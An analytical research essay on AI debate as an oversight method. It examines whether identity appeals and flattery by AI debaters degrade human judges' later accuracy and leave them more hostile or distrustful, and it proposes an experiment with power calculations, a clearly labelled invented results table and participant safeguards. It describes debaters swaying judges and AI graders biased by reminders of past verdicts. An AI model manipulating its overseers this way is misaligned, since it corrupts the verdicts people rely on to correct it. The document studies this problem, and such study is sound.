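A judge who leaves one debate hostile or distrustful may decide the next one less accurately, even if the two cases are unrelated. This effect is called carryover. If it is real, even someone who cares only about accurate verdicts has to protect the judge from becoming hostile or distrustful.

Distrust and hostility would probably lead to different mistakes. A distrustful judge gives less weight to what the debaters write and more to what she already believed, while a hostile judge favours the answer that suits her side. In the earlier worked example, if lingering hostility lowered the judge's cut-off for her party's answer by 0.2, her accuracy would rise from 70% to 77% when that answer is correct and fall to 63% when it isn't. Her average would stay just under 70%.

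Distrust could also affect more cases than hostility could. A judge's hostility towards liberals is unlikely to affect her verdict on a mathematical proof, but if she has stopped believing AI debaters, she may discount a sound argument on any subject. A change in her values could alter later verdicts too, though mainly on questions about values.

### When people think an AI is against their party

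There is good evidence that distrust weakens sound arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one misconception with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the view that most academic economists hold, and not to make up evidence. Before the conversation, people saw one of four things:

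- a blank waiting screen
- a general warning that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to balance them
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed
- the same partisan warning, plus facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, to that party

Afterwards, people rated their agreement with the misconception again, on a scale from 0 to 4.

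| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Blank screen** | 1.20 | none |
| **Partisan warning** | 0.93 | 23% |
| **Partisan warning with Altman** | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the strongest warning runs from 16% to 40%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is clearly not zero. After the blank screen, 34% of people abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. The general warning made almost no difference.

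Distrustful people kept paying attention. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more than the others. The effect was not significantly larger among people who strongly disliked the other party, which suggests that distrust of an AI system can make its arguments less persuasive even without much hostility.

If distrust removed 28% of the accuracy that judges gained in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, a distrustful group would finish at about 53% accuracy instead of 58%. Judges who began with the wrong general belief would lose nearly seven points, and those with the correct belief just over two, because the first group had more to learn from the debate. This is only a rough illustration, since DiGiuseppe and Robison measured agreement with a claim, not the accuracy of verdicts.

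Their experiment also had a single AI system that argued for the experts' view, so people who resisted it usually stayed wrong. In a debate, one side normally defends a false answer, and distrusting that side helps the judge. Distrust does harm when she discounts both debaters equally or distrusts the one who is right.

It is less clear that identity appeals would cause this kind of distrust. People became harder to persuade when they thought the AI was against their party, but merely reading that AI can be biased had almost no effect. In the vaccination case, both debaters claim to be on the conservative judge's side, so she might find them insincere without seeing them as political enemies. Distrust seems more likely if one debater speaks as a liberal. The judge might then discount anything that sounds liberal in later debates, which would make her biased as well as harder to inform.

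The warning, the conversation and the final questions all came in one session, so this was not a test of carryover. But the distrust extended beyond the topic of the conversation. After the strongest warning, people's general trust in AI chatbots was lower by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and their willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again by about a fifth.

### Conflicting health news and later advice

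The closest direct test of carryover is *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*. Nagler, Vogel and colleagues asked whether people who have seen conflicting health information become less receptive to later health messages on unrelated topics where the evidence is clear and consistent. According to the trial registration on MedPath, they planned to recruit about 1,800 American adults and show them news stories and social media content at two points over 28 days.

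A summary from the University of Minnesota reports that people who had seen the earlier conflict were more resistant to later health campaign advertisements and thought less of the behaviours the advertisements recommended. The effect worked largely through resentment of health recommendations and research in general. Seeing experts disagree apparently lowered people's opinion of health advice as a whole.

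A debate judge could generalise in the same way. If two AI debaters contradict each other and both flatter her, she may conclude that nothing an AI debater writes is worth much, and then give too little weight to decisive evidence the following week.

However, the experiment tested conflicting information, not identity appeals. Every debate contains conflicting claims, even one without identity appeals, so this kind of carryover might be a drawback of debate itself. Identity appeals would make it worse only if they caused more resentment than disagreement alone does. Debate may also cause less resentment than health news, because each debater has to answer the other, while a newspaper reader often never learns which of two stories was right.

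The outcome also differed from a verdict, because participants responded to advertisements that all pointed in one direction, whereas a judge chooses between two answers. Someone who resists every message equally may still recognize which of two arguments is better. The experiment therefore makes carryover through distrust plausible, but we can't estimate from it how many verdicts would change.

### Does less hostility lead to fairer judgments?

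*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five survey experiments testing whether reducing hostility makes people's judgments less partisan, as it should if hostility makes them judge by side. The results mostly suggest that it doesn't.

In four of the five, participants played three rounds of a game with someone they believed supported the other party. That player could send the participant money, which the researchers tripled, and the participant then decided how much to send back. For some participants the player sent a large amount, and for others nothing. The researchers led participants to believe that the player's choice depended mainly on their party.

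People who met the generous player became much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable with the idea of dealing with its members. But they were no more supportive of democratic norms and no less loyal to their own party's representatives in Congress.

The result most relevant to a debate judge is that warmer feelings towards the other party made no difference to people's factual estimates. The researchers reminded participants that Donald Trump had been president for the past four years, then asked them to estimate the unemployment rate and the number of deaths from COVID-19. Both questions have a correct answer that could embarrass one party, much like the question of whether the vaccination rule worked.

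Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, reached a similar result in three studies with 8,385 people. The exercises they tested included writing about someone the participant liked from the other party and watching a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain. These exercises made people about two to four degrees warmer towards the other party, but did not reduce their support for undemocratic candidates or political violence. This is weaker evidence about judges, because such attitudes are less like a verdict than an estimate of unemployment is.

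A much larger experiment gives the idea some support. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 32,059 Americans and found that 23 of the 25 treatments reduced hostility towards the other party. The researchers also measured how much people doubted facts that suited the other party, such as that its candidate had lawfully won a presidential election. Treatments that reduced hostility more also tended to reduce this bias more (correlation 0.45).

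But only five treatments reduced the bias significantly, so most of those that reduced hostility had no clear effect on how people judged facts. The correlation also doesn't show that hostility causes the bias. A video of likeable opponents could make viewers both warmer towards the other party and more willing to believe its claims, without either change causing the other.

All these experiments tried mainly to reduce hostility, while identity appeals might increase it. Increasing hostility need not have the opposite effects of reducing it. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that increasing hostility might have consequences they didn't find, and they leave open whether effects build up over time.

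The null results may also be specific to the United States. In a 2026 survey experiment in nine democracies, people in several European countries became warmer towards their opponents and more supportive of everyone's democratic rights. Berntzen, one of the researchers, told the University of Bergen that generalising from America can be misleading, and that hostility there may be too high for an experiment to reduce. High hostility doesn't explain the American results very well, since the experiments there did reduce it.

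Distrust is therefore a better-supported reason than hostility to expect a changed judge to decide later cases worse. Hostility may affect whom a judge wants as a friend or neighbour without affecting how she decides a factual question.

### How small losses could add up

Even a small carryover effect could matter if someone judges debates every day. As an illustration, suppose each debate with identity appeals costs the judge half a percentage point of accuracy on the next case, compared with a plain debate. Suppose also that a share *r* of the loss she has already built up remains each time. If L<sub>n</sub> is her loss after *n* debates, and she starts with none, then:

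L<sub>n</sub> = 0.5 + r × L<sub>n−1</sub>

If *r* is 0.9, she loses 0.5 points after one debate, 0.95 after two and about 1.36 after three. The loss levels off at 0.5/(1 − *r*), or 5 points, where the amount that fades each time equals the half point that each new debate adds. If *r* is 0.2, the loss levels off almost immediately at about 0.6 points. If nothing fades, *r* is 1 and the loss grows without limit.

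Nobody has measured *r* for the accuracy of debate judges, but studies of hostility give some idea of how quickly such effects fade. In the 25-treatment experiment, Voelkel and colleagues found that the effects on hostility had shrunk to 32% of their original size after about two weeks. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), which combined results for 77 treatments, also found that effects decayed within two weeks. In the television experiment by Mutz and Reeves, trust in politics recovered within a month.

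The value of *r* depends on how often the judge works. If an effect fades at a steady rate and 32% of it remains after 14 days, about 92% remains from one day to the next. A judge who reads one debate a day would then have an *r* of 0.92, and her loss would settle at about 6.4 points. A judge who reads one every two weeks would have an *r* of 0.32, and her loss would settle at about 0.7 points.

At ten debates a day, the same calculation gives a loss of more than 60 points. That is absurd for a judge who starts at 70% and could get half her verdicts right by tossing a coin. At that pace, each new debate would have to lower her accuracy by less than the last, perhaps because she gets used to the appeals. The model is therefore useful mainly for showing why the pace of work matters. The half point is also an invented figure, and the true loss could be zero.

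Researchers would need about 130,000 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss this small after a single debate. An experiment with a few thousand people and one session could miss an effect large enough to matter over months of judging.

### Replacing or resting judges

A developer who cares only about verdicts could easily respond by replacing judges before the loss builds up or giving them time off. Both would help in the model. Two weeks of rest would reduce a loss of 6.4 points to about 2. If *r* is 0.9 and the developer brings in a new judge after every five cases, the average loss over those five is 0.9 points, compared with the 5 points that a permanent judge would eventually reach.

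But a new judge hasn't yet learned how debaters dodge a question or which kinds of evidence tend to prove unreliable. Suppose each of her first ten cases adds 0.4 points to her accuracy and later cases add nothing. The table combines this gain with the loss from carryover. Each figure is the average change in accuracy compared with a new judge on her first case.

| | Replaced after 5 cases | Replaced after 20 cases | Never replaced, in the long run |
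|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss fades slowly (r = 0.9)** | −0.1 points | +0.1 points | −1.0 points |
| **Loss fades quickly (r = 0.2)** | +0.3 points | +2.3 points | +3.4 points |

If the loss fades slowly, replacing judges improves accuracy by about a point. If it fades quickly, replacing them after five cases lowers accuracy by about three points, because the developer keeps losing experienced judges to prevent a loss that would have stayed small anyway. So a developer would need to know roughly how fast the loss fades before deciding how often to replace judges.

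Some debates also need judges with rare expertise. If only 30 people can follow an argument about the design of a vaccine trial, the developer can't bring in someone new every week. Longer breaks are more practical, but they reduce the number of debates those 30 people can judge. Letting judges leave whenever they've had enough causes a different problem, since those who stay may be the ones who enjoy conflict.

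Replacing judges also does little for the judges themselves. A judge who has come to despise her liberal neighbours may still despise them after her contract ends, and the developer has no further reason to notice because she no longer gives verdicts.

Sharing the work among more people may not reduce the total harm. Suppose each debate makes its judge half a degree colder towards the other party, and the feeling fades at the same rate in everyone. A thousand debates then cause the same total coldness, added up over people and days, whether ten people judge 100 debates each or 200 people judge five each. Each judge in the larger group is affected less, which may be fairer, and sharing the work avoids turning a few people into committed partisans. But many more families and neighbours have to live with someone slightly more hostile. To reduce the total, the developer has to reduce the appeals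 to identity or the number of debates that people judge.

### AI judges that start afresh

An AI judge can begin every case in the same state, which no human can do. Kenton and colleagues, for example, kept their judge model fixed throughout training. If a fixed judge also sees nothing from earlier cases, one debate can't affect its verdict in the next, so the loss in the accumulation model doesn't occur.

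An AI judge that starts each debate afresh can still be swayed during a debate, and an identity appeal that sways it once will probably sway it again in later cases. A human judge who has caught a debater inventing quotations will probably check the next quotation more carefully. A fresh AI judge can't do this unless someone changes its instructions or shows it what happened.

A developer could instead keep earlier debates in the AI judge's context, the text it reads before answering. The judge could then learn from past tricks, but past appeals might also keep influencing it. That influence would last until someone cleared the context, whereas a person's irritation might fade over time.

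Keeping past verdicts in view also lets debaters exploit them. One of the AI graders that Hwang and colleagues tested gave higher scores when an identity appeal came with a reminder of its past decisions. A debater who can point to real past verdicts might sway the judge in the same way, by saying that a consistent conservative who ruled against the last school requirement must rule against this one.

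Retraining an AI judge on past verdicts could turn a temporary leaning into a lasting one. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, and the verdicts come from people with the strong leaning in the earlier worked example. These people pick their party's answer about 65% of the time, although it is correct only half the time. A model that learned to predict their verdicts accurately would pick that answer about as often.

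The human judges might lose their leaning after a month's rest, but a model trained on their verdicts would keep it until someone retrained it on better ones. If the model also learned from its own past verdicts, it would learn to repeat its errors, with no rested human to correct them. A developer who trains an AI judge on human verdicts therefore still has to worry about the state of the human judges. The developer could at least record how many debates each person had read before each verdict and, before training, check whether later verdicts lean more than earlier ones.

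## How to measure both outcomes in one experiment

A single experiment could test whether opposing identity appeals leave verdicts accurate and whether they harm the judge. Researchers would have to keep the factual arguments the same in every version of a debate, so that any difference between groups of judges comes from the appeals. They would also have to ask the judges about much more than their verdicts.

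### Five groups of judges

The researchers could start by writing plain debates on 40 factual questions with known answers. The correct answer would suit conservatives on half the questions and liberals on the other half, and the debater who speaks first would be right half the time. They would then write identity appeals for both debaters, in one version for conservative judges and another for liberal ones, and assign each judge at random to one of five groups:

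- **Neither:** both debaters give only their evidence.
- **First only:** the first debater adds identity appeals.
- **Second only:** the second debater adds them.
- **Both:** both debaters add them.
- **No debate:** the judge reads a text of the same length about something unrelated and non-political, then answers the question.

A debater who makes no appeal would get neutral sentences of the same length, in case judges favour whoever writes more. Liu and colleagues similarly rewrote one side's turns in their debates and left the other side's unchanged. All judges would earn a small bonus for a correct verdict, to discourage them from picking an answer just to support their party.

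The most important comparison is between "both" and "neither". If accuracy is the same in these two groups, the appeals have offset each other in the verdicts. If judges in the "both" group end up more hostile, less trusting or more extreme, the appeals caused the change, because everything else was the same. Comparing "neither" with "no debate" shows how debate without appeals affects people.

The two groups in which only one debater appeals show whether the appeals work at all. If a single appeal doesn't sway any judges, two opposing appeals have no effects to cancel out. The researchers should measure how often judges choose the first debater's answer rather than average accuracy, because an appeal raises accuracy when its debater is right and lowers it when he is wrong. If judges choose that answer 50% of the time in the plain debate, 60% when only the first debater appeals and 40% when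 only the second does, the appeals clearly work.

Comparing these groups also tests the conjecture that two appeals can cancel out in a verdict but add up in the judge's feelings. If each appeal alone polarizes judges by two degrees and both together polarize them by four, the effects add up. If both together have less effect than one alone, judges may have noticed the flattery and turned against it.

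Participants might guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* argues that this is less likely when every group does the same task, because participants can't tell which version is the important one. This applies to comparisons among the four debate groups but not to comparisons with the "no debate" group, so a small difference from that group is less trustworthy.

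Keeping the evidence fixed also makes the experiment less realistic. In a real debate, flattery might displace evidence, or the opponent might point it out. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of the appeals themselves. A later experiment could let the debaters write freely.

### Scoring the verdicts

As well as overall accuracy, the researchers should calculate the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the truth favours the judge's side − accuracy when it favours the other side

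The gap can reveal a leaning that overall accuracy hides, as in the earlier worked example.

Neither figure takes account of how sure the judges are. The Brier score does. For each case, the judge gives a probability *p* that a claim is true, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Over *N* cases:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

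Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the vaccination rule raised the rate, which is true, and 80% sure that a new bus service reduced traffic, which is false. Her scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which average 0.34. A more cautious judge who says 60% both times gets 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26. Each judge got one case right and one wrong, but the first was more confident in her mistake. Appeals to identity could make judges more confident in this way without changing any verdicts.

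In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The judges in consultancy would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

For a Brier score, it is better to ask judges directly how likely the claim is to be true than to ask how confident they are in their answer. Carro and colleagues used a confidence scale from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". A judge who picks an answer and reports zero confidence probably means that she was guessing, not that her answer is certainly wrong.

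### Scoring the judge's state

The standard measure of feelings towards the parties is the thermometer gap, which is the judge's rating of her own party minus her rating of the other party, each from 0 to 100. Researchers should report both ratings as well as the gap, because the gap would not change if both ratings fell by the same amount.

The survey questions also need to specify whom the judge is rating. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022), in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, show that vague questions exaggerate hostility because they lead people to rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other party. This is a particular problem here because the appeals may change whom the judge pictures. After reading about "the liberals on the board", she might rate liberals lower because she is thinking of politicians, even if her feelings about her liberal neighbors haven't changed. Asking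 about "ordinary people who vote for the other party, including those who rarely discuss politics" would reduce the problem.

**Social distance** questions ask how comfortable the judge would be, from 0 to 100, if someone from the other party moved in next door, became a close friend or married into her family. Her score is the average of the three answers. These questions measure the harm to neighbours more directly than a thermometer does. But they record how she expects to feel, and she may behave differently towards actual neighbours.

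The judge should rate her trust in each debater, in the debate process and in AI in general separately, because the debater who defended the false answer may deserve her distrust, while the other debater and unrelated AI systems probably don't.

The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 items, each rated from 1 to 7. Its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched videos of trustworthy or untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted two scales much better than one, so they recommend averaging the first five items as distrust and the other seven as trust, and never combining the two scores.

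Measuring trust and distrust separately is useful because low trust can have different causes. Someone who has never seen an AI debate may have little trust or distrust in it, while someone who has caught a debater flattering her may have little trust and a lot of distrust. A single score could make the two look alike. But Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between the two scales may partly reflect their wording, since the trust items are positive and the distrust items are negative.

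Asking all 12 questions about each of the two debaters, the process and AI in general would make 48 questions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly. The researchers could reduce the total to 21 by using the short version for the debaters and the process, and keeping the full questionnaire for AI in general, where a lasting loss of trust would matter most.

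**Extremity on the issue.** Before and after the debate, the judge rates her position on a scale from 0 (for example, complete opposition to school vaccination requirements) to 100 (complete support). The chatbot study on partisan expectations scored movement away from the midpoint of 50 as more extreme. Under that scoring, a judge who moves from 60 to 75 gets +15, but one who moves from 45 to 70 gets −25 because she moved against her original side, even though her view is now stronger. The researchers should therefore publish the positions themselves and count judges who cross the midpoint separately.

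This gives at least seven measures of the judge's state. If the appeals had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the 5% level would be about 30%. The researchers should name the most important measure before they collect data. The thermometer gap is a sensible choice because other studies have used it.

### The order of the questions

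Asking someone about her party just before a debate might make her think about her loyalties even if neither debater mentions them. The plain debate would then no longer be free of identity cues. The researchers could ask these questions a week earlier, in a survey that appears unrelated.

After the first debate, every judge would read a second one on a different topic, with no appeals in any group. If judges who had seen two appeals were less accurate in this second debate than judges who had seen none, that would be evidence of carryover. Half of the second debates should concern a question whose answer the parties care about, and half a neutral one, such as an engineering problem. Lower accuracy on both kinds of question would suggest that the judges have become distrustful, while lower accuracy only on the partisan kind would suggest hostility.

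The questions about feelings and trust could also influence the second debate. To check for this, half the judges could answer them before that debate and half afterwards.

A month later, the researchers would repeat the questions about the judge's state. In the chatbot study, 82% of participants completed the follow-up, and dropout did not differ significantly between conditions. It might differ in this experiment, and if the judges whom the appeals angered most don't come back, the harm will seem to fade faster than it does. The researchers would therefore need to compare dropout across the groups.

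### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose that 100 judges read the plain debate and 100 read the version with both appeals. The first group is right 70% of the time and the second 62%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 5, so the study is too small to distinguish no effect from a large loss of accuracy.

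Reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. A result can fail to reach significance because there is no difference worth caring about, or because the study could not detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, nearly all of which relied on a non-significant result.

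The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically insignificant difference as an effect. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a claim related to the one debated, and report that the benefit of debate carried over to it, citing a rise in accuracy from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for that rise was 1.0, so the result is weak evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. For the debate experiment, it would work as follows:

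1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, such as five percentage points.
2. They test whether they can reject a loss of five points or more.
3. They test whether they can reject a gain of five points or more.
4. If they can reject both, they conclude that the appeals changed accuracy by less than five points.

With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 percentage points. Suppose accuracy is 70% with neither appeal and 69% with both. With 1,440 judges in each group, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.8, so the researchers can conclude that accuracy changed by less than five points. With 300 in each group, it runs from −7.2 to +5.2, so they can't tell whether the change was smaller than five points.

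A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. With 10,000 judges in each group, a fall from 70% to 68% would clearly be both real and smaller than five points. Whether to worry about that fall depends on whether five points was a sensible margin.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin can use the smallest effect their sample allows them to test. That would be a bad idea here, because a developer could run a small study and announce that accuracy was "equivalent" after a large drop. By Lakens's figures, a study with 100 people in each group can test a margin of about 0.41 standard deviations, which is 19 percentage points when accuracy is 70%.

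Tomek and colleagues instead suggest setting the margin by asking what difference would change a decision. In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy by ten points, so a five-point loss would erase half of that advantage. Five points is therefore about the largest margin that is easy to defend, and a developer who plans to train a model on the verdicts may want a smaller one.

### How many judges

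For an equivalence test on accuracy, the approximate number of judges needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × *a*(1 − *a*) × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *m*²

Here *a* is the expected accuracy, *m* is the margin, *z*₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 1.282 for an 80% chance of success if the appeals make no difference. With an accuracy of 70% and a margin of five points, this gives 2 × 0.21 × 8.56 / 0.0025, or about 1,440.

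The researchers would measure the thermometer gap to detect harm. The standard deviation among participants in the chatbot study was about 30 degrees. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-degree difference between two groups, the researchers would need 2 × 30² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3², or about 1,570 judges in each group.

Asking judges the same question before the debate greatly reduces the number of judges needed, because much of the variation in their ratings comes from differences between people that already existed. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36% of 1,570, or about 565. A correlation of 0.8 is realistic, since the margins of error in the chatbot study imply roughly 0.9 immediately after the conversation and 0.8 a month later.

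| Aim | Judges per group |
|---|---|
| **Show that accuracy changed by less than 5 points** | 1,440 |
| **Show only that it did not fall by 5 points or more** | 1,040 |
| **Show that it changed by less than 2 points** | 9,000 |
| **Detect a 3-degree change in the thermometer gap** | 1,570 |
| **Detect the same change with an earlier rating (*r* = 0.8)** | 565 |

A developer who worries only about losing accuracy needs just one of the two tests, so she can use the second row. Someone who claims the appeals offset each other needs both tests.

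The groups can differ in size. The "both" and "neither" groups need 1,440 judges each. About 400 in each single-appeal group would be enough to detect a ten-point shift towards one debater. Starting the "no debate" group with 690 people would leave about 565 after a month if 82% return. The total is 4,370 people. Testing precisely whether the two appeals' effects on feelings are additive would require larger single-appeal groups.

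The accuracy gap is harder to estimate precisely because it compares two halves of each group. With 1,440 judges per group, the researchers could rule out a ten-point change in the gap, but not a five-point change. They would still be able to detect a leaning as strong as the one in the worked example.

These calculations treat each verdict as independent, but with 40 questions, 36 judges in each of the two largest groups would read the same debate and may well make the same mistake. Using every question equally often in every group accounts for differences in difficulty. But if the appeals work much better on some questions than on others, the researchers will need more judges, and preferably more questions.

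### An invented set of results

Suppose the experiment produces the results below. All the figures are invented. Before the first debate, the average thermometer gap was 47 degrees in every group.

| | No debate | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 55% | 70% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| **Chose first debater's answer** | – | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| **Accuracy gap (points)** | 20 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
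| **Brier score** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| **Thermometer gap (degrees)** | 47 | 44 | 46 | 46 | 48 |
| **Trust in AI (1 to 7)** | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| **Accuracy in the later debate** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| **Thermometer gap after a month** | 47 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 47 |

Each appeal moves ten judges in a hundred towards the debater who makes it. When both debaters make one, the effects on the verdicts offset each other, and accuracy stays within the five-point margin. But the two appeals leave judges four degrees more polarized than the plain debate does (95% confidence interval about 2.7 to 5.3 degrees).

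Comparing "both" only with "no debate" would hide most of this harm, because the difference there is just one degree.

A developer who cares only about verdicts would accept these appeals. The Brier score suggests that judges became overconfident, which might concern her, especially if she gives confident judges more weight. She would also have to be careful about the later debate. A one-point loss is within the margin, but the experiment can't rule out a loss of half a point per debate, which could build up in someone who judges every day.

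A developer who also wants to protect judges would remove the appeals, because the plain debate was just as accurate and left them less hostile. After a month the difference was down to one degree, with an interval from about −0.5 to 2.5, so it may have disappeared. The developer could still reasonably object to a month of extra hostility, particularly if her judges read a new debate every week.

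Different results would reduce the disagreement between the two developers. If accuracy in the "both" group had been 60%, both developers would reject the appeals. If the judges' feelings, trust and attitudes had been equivalent in the "both" and "neither" groups, the argument from harm would fail, leaving only the objection to manipulation.

### Running the same experiment on AI judges

Parts of this experiment are easier to run with AI judges. Researchers can show a model every version of each debate, each in a fresh context, and count how often the appeals change its verdict. They can also measure carryover by leaving one debate in the model's context, giving it a second, and checking whether its second verdict depends on whether the first debate contained appeals.

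Running one model 1,440 times shows how consistently that model responds. It gives little information about how other models would respond, so it is not equivalent to recruiting 1,440 people. To generalise, the researchers need many different debates and several models.

A model can also fill in a feeling thermometer, and its ratings might well change after a debate full of identity appeals, but this isn't equivalent to a change in a person. The model has learned from human writing how people answer such questions, and it will give quite different ratings if told to play a conservative or a liberal. Human answers are unreliable too, but researchers can compare them with what the same person does over the following weeks, such as whom she chooses to spend time with. They can't make this comparison for a fixed model that starts each case afresh, because the debate doesn't affect what it does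 later.

A thermometer rating can't settle the open question of whether AI models have feelings, but researchers can measure behaviour. Straight after the debate, they could ask the model to grade two identical essays, one with a conservative author's name and one with a liberal's. If the identity appeals widen the difference between the grades, the model has become more partisan in a way that could affect its work.

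AI judges cannot replace human judges in measuring harm to people. But before any human reads the debates, the researchers could use AI judges to find those in which the neutral sentences accidentally reveal the answer.

### The people taking part

The experiment deliberately tries to make some of its participants think worse of others, so it needs stronger safeguards than an ordinary survey.

Before consenting, participants should know that they will read political arguments by AI systems, that some are false, and that some may try to influence them unfairly or make them think worse of other people. The chatbot study cites evidence that effects in survey experiments remain largely the same even when participants know the purpose, though researchers often worry that telling them will spoil the results. The researchers could therefore safely disclose more than they usually do, and withhold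 only which group each person is in.

Because the judge can't consent for her neighbours, the appeals should be no harsher than what people already see in ordinary political advertising, and none should describe the other side as less than human or excuse violence. The researchers should also avoid questions on which a false belief could hurt someone. They could probably ask whether a local rule raised the vaccination rate, but they shouldn't ask whether the vaccine is safe.

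Everyone should learn the correct answers in a debriefing at the end of the first session, but when to explain the identity appeals is harder to decide. If the researchers explain them immediately, the follow-up can't show how long the effects last without an explanation, but waiting leaves some people more hostile for a month without knowing why. As a compromise, the researchers could run a small pilot first and delay the explanation only if the pilot shows small effects. They could also explain the appeals immediately to a random half of each group to test whether the explanation helps.

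Researchers can also use the debriefing to test for manipulation, by asking judges whether they still count the appeals as reasons once they know how the appeals work. The researchers should send the explanation to everyone, including people who never return. If 18% drop out, nearly 800 of the 4,370 participants will not return.

Participants should be able to leave at any time with full pay. The researchers should decide in advance when to stop the experiment. For example, they could check the results after the first 200 judges in each group, and stop if judges who read both appeals are at least six degrees more polarized than those who read neither. If each judge has an earlier rating, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Someone outside the research team should do the check, because the team has an interest in finishing.

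That check should include support for political violence. In the chatbot study, most people's support was close to zero, and rarely above 20 on a 100-point scale. A rise would therefore be easy to see, and no finding about debate would justify causing one.

Each participant would read only one debate with identity appeals, so the experiment can't show directly what happens to someone who judges such debates for a living. A study in which people read dozens would measure that, but it would be hard to justify until the first experiment had shown that the effects of a single debate are small and fade quickly.
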